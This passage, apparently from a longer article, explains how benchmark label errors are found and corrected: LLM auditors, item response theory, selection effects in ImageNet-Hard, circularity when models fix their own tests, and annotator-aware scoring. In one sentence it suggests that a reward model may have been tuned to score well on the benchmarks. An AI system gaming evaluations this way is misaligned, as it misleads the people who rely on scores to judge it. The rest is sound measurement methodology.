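*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the instructions, files and scoring rules of 34,285 tasks. The model flagged 25.7 percent of them as having a major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was lowest for mathematics (13.2 percent) and highest for safety (42.2 percent), where scoring often depends on a language model or a complicated rubric.

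Nobody checked most of these reports. Experts reviewed 56 of the major issues and fully confirmed 73 percent, and at least partly confirmed 91 percent. Applying the 73 percent figure to all the flagged tasks would lower the overall rate to about 19 percent, but the 56 issues came from only 12 benchmarks. The auditor also misses faults. A version of it that could read models' attempts at the tasks fully identified 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had fixed independently.

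Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6 percent and on SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, by 9.9 percent. These increases are weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing any group of tasks that models often fail would raise the average.

### How auditors find errors

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so most auditors begin with the questions that strong models answer differently from the key. Confident learning finds such questions using a single model's predicted probabilities. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They describe their error counts as lower bounds, because this method misses a bad question if every model gives the recorded answer.

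Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the pattern of answers across many models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, write the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key on question i as

P = c_i + (d_i − c_i) / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ − b_i))).

Here b_i is the question's difficulty and a_i is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the key at a rate of c_i and the strongest at a rate of d_i. On a sound question with four options, c_i is about 0.25 and d_i is close to 1. If the key is wrong, weak models still match it about a quarter of the time by guessing, but strong models almost never do. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, once with d_i fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and rank questions by how much better the second version fits.

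They applied the method to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. It worked from strong models' opinions, so its verdicts are not independent of the disagreement that produced the ranking, and the true figure may be lower. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key did almost as well, at 91.5 percent. The method also needs many models. With only seven, its precision on the top 100 questions fell from 98 to 71 percent.

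A difficult question can look exactly like a mislabelled one if weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the ranking as a list for people to review. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab similarly flagged questions on which success did not correlate with success on the rest of the test. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84 percent of them were flawed, depending on the benchmark.

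Some of the faults came from the grading software. About 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid, nearly all because the software rejected correct answers over details such as writing "$4.00" instead of "4". Revising GSM8K moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

Once auditors have a list of wrong keys, they can measure how often each model repeats the mistakes. On the preference questions that Land and Bikel's method flagged, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlap with the benchmarks, or tuned it to score well on them. It could also have the same bias as the people or programs that made the labels.

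### Hard or mislabelled?

Developers often make a harder test by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. Guo examined what this selects in ImageNet, chosen because ReImageNet provides new labels for all its validation images. Excluding images with an uncertain verdict, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels got wrong, the share was 61 percent. Another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 percent had a correct label and a single labelled object, which is the kind of image a test builder hopes to find.

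Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that every model fails, and c the share of mislabelled images that every model fails. The share of wrong labels among the selected images is then

πc / f.

Adding models quickly removes correctly labelled images from the set that every model fails on, so f shrinks faster than c. Here f was 3.8 percent, which implies that c was about 21 percent. At least one of the 66 classifiers therefore reproduced the wrong label on roughly four in five mislabelled images. When every model fails on an image, that is a good sign its label is wrong, but this test finds only about a fifth of the errors.

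The effect also appears in ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of images that a model failed to classify in any of 324 crops. Of the images taken from ImageNet, 32 percent have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also began with images that models got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. One annotator, who could not see any model's output, found wrong labels on about 10 percent of a sample of these pictures, no more than in ImageNet itself.

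Correcting ImageNet-Hard changed the best model's score less than one might expect from the error rate. When Guo accepted the new labels alongside the old ones, the model's accuracy on the ImageNet images rose from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. When only the new labels counted, on images that contained a valid category, it rose from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. The model gained credit for many answers previously marked wrong, but lost credit for 13 percent of its originally correct answers, which named objects that were not in the picture. The order of the 103 models tested hardly changed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.93 (1 means an identical order). High error rates therefore do not always change a ranking as much as they did for text-to-SQL.

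### Using models to correct their own tests

Many auditors now use language models to choose which questions people check, then rank language models on the corrected test. The ranking can favour the model that chose the questions, even if the people make no mistakes.

Suppose a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 100 wrong labels, and models A and B each answer 70 of those 100 questions correctly. Reviewers check only the questions on which A disagrees with the label, so they fix the 70 that A answered correctly. A now gets credit for all 100, because its answers match the 30 wrong labels that remain. If B's errors are independent of A's, B gets credit for 49 of the fixed questions and 9 of the other 30, or 58 in total. This difference of 42 questions puts A 4.2 percentage points ahead on the whole test, although the two models are equally accurate on these 100 questions and were tied on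 them before the review.

Flagging questions with models from several developers reduces the problem only as far as the models make different mistakes. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge labels, and counted an error only when both reported one. They found 68 percent of the wrong labels on ImageNet images chosen because models had failed on them, but only 7 percent of those that the annotator had found in ImageNet-A. Reviewers can estimate how many errors the models missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged questions. If careful reviewers find no errors in a sample of 200, the error rate among the unflagged questions is probably below 1.5 percent.

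*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) partly answers the worry about circularity. The task is to choose the dictionary sense in which a sentence uses a word. After a language model changed 21 percent of the training labels, a system trained on the revised set scored higher than before against the original human test labels. No model in the study had helped to make those test labels, so imitation of the language model could not explain the gain. The paper also reports that two different language models made nearly the same corrections, but this is weaker evidence because models can share mistakes. The main check supports the revised training labels. To run the same check, a project that uses models to correct its test labels would need to keep some human-labelled questions that the models do not revise.

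### Questions with no single answer

Some labels can't be corrected because the question has no single correct answer. In VQA v2, a test of questions about photographs, ten annotators answer each question and the most common answer becomes the official one. In a large sample, Guo found that 19 percent of questions had an official answer that fewer than half of the annotators had given. The share was 66 percent among questions that all six tested models got wrong. Selecting questions that models get wrong can therefore turn up disagreements between annotators as well as label errors.

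Vendrow and colleagues removed ambiguous questions so that every remaining failure would be the model's fault. This suits a test of reliability, but it prevents the test from showing how a model handles ambiguity, for instance whether it asks what the user meant. VQA's scoring rule keeps such questions and does not count an answer as a failure if at least three annotators gave it, but this means an answer can pass even if most annotators would reject it.

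Land and Bikel point out that comparisons between two nearly equal responses can still be useful for training, where random errors average out over many examples. They make poor test questions because a test treats each label as correct. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, comparing the model's output with the split among annotators is more informative than comparing it with a single answer.

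### Ranking systems with several labels per item

Annotators often judge systems' responses directly, so their disagreements affect the ranking. STABLEVAL, the method that Bonagiri and colleagues proposed, estimates each annotator's error rates in the same way as Dawid and Skene's method but does not reduce each response to one label. If γ_ic is the estimated probability that response i belongs to quality level c, and v(c) is the credit for that level, the response earns

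credit(i) = Σ_c γ_ic v(c).

Suppose incorrect, partly correct and correct responses earn credits of 0, 0.5 and 1. A response with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for these levels earns 0.75, whereas choosing the most likely level would give it 1. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL to produce rankings that change little when some annotators are left out. They tested it on MT-Bench, where 65 annotators had judged six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6 percent of responses. As the annotators varied, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.197 with STABLEVAL and 0.259 with majority voting, but both methods gave the same final order. On 39 medical summaries with only two annotators, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority voting (0.587 against 0.503).

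A stable ranking can also be inaccurate. For example, ranking the systems alphabetically would always give the same order. In simulations with known answers, Dawid and Skene's method always estimated the systems' scores more accurately than STABLEVAL did. With three labels per item, even majority voting was more accurate than STABLEVAL. STABLEVAL had a clear advantage over majority voting when many annotators were adversarial, but this is not typical of labeling projects.

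### More items or more labels per item?

A project with a fixed budget can label more items or collect more labels for each one. Let σ_b² be the variance between items in the share of annotators who approve of a system's response, and σ_w² the average variance between annotators judging the same response. With n items and k labels for each, the variance of the system's average score is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / n.

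Suppose the variance between items, σ_b², is 0.07, the variance between labels on the same item, σ_w², is 0.14, and the project can afford 1,000 labels. One label on each of 1,000 items gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, while five labels on each of 200 items give 2.2. Labeling new items is therefore better if they cost nothing beyond the label. If preparing an item costs C times as much as a label, the best number of labels per item is (σ_w/σ_b)√C, which is four in this example when C is 8.

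Labeling more items can also be better than collecting more labels per item when comparing two models on noisy labels. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and another 85 percent, annotators are right 80 percent of the time, and all errors are independent. With one label on each of 3,000 questions, the expected gap between the models is 3.0 points, or 3.5 standard errors. A majority vote of three on each of 1,000 questions raises the expected gap to 4.0 points, but this is only 2.7 standard errors because there are fewer questions.

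Measuring how annotators split on an item requires several labels for that item, and having several labels also makes absolute scores more accurate. Bonagiri and colleagues found in simulations that going from three labels per item to nine cut the average squared error of majority-vote scores by 77 percent, but raised ranking accuracy only from 99.2 to 100 percent. They did not compare this with spending the same money on more items.

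A project can also label most questions once and collect several labels for a random subset to estimate the annotators' error rate, ε. For yes-or-no questions with random errors, a model's true accuracy is (S − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where S is its measured score. If ε is 0.2, a measured score of 74 percent corresponds to a true accuracy of 90 percent. The correction fails if the model and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, as they would on the dialect greeting.
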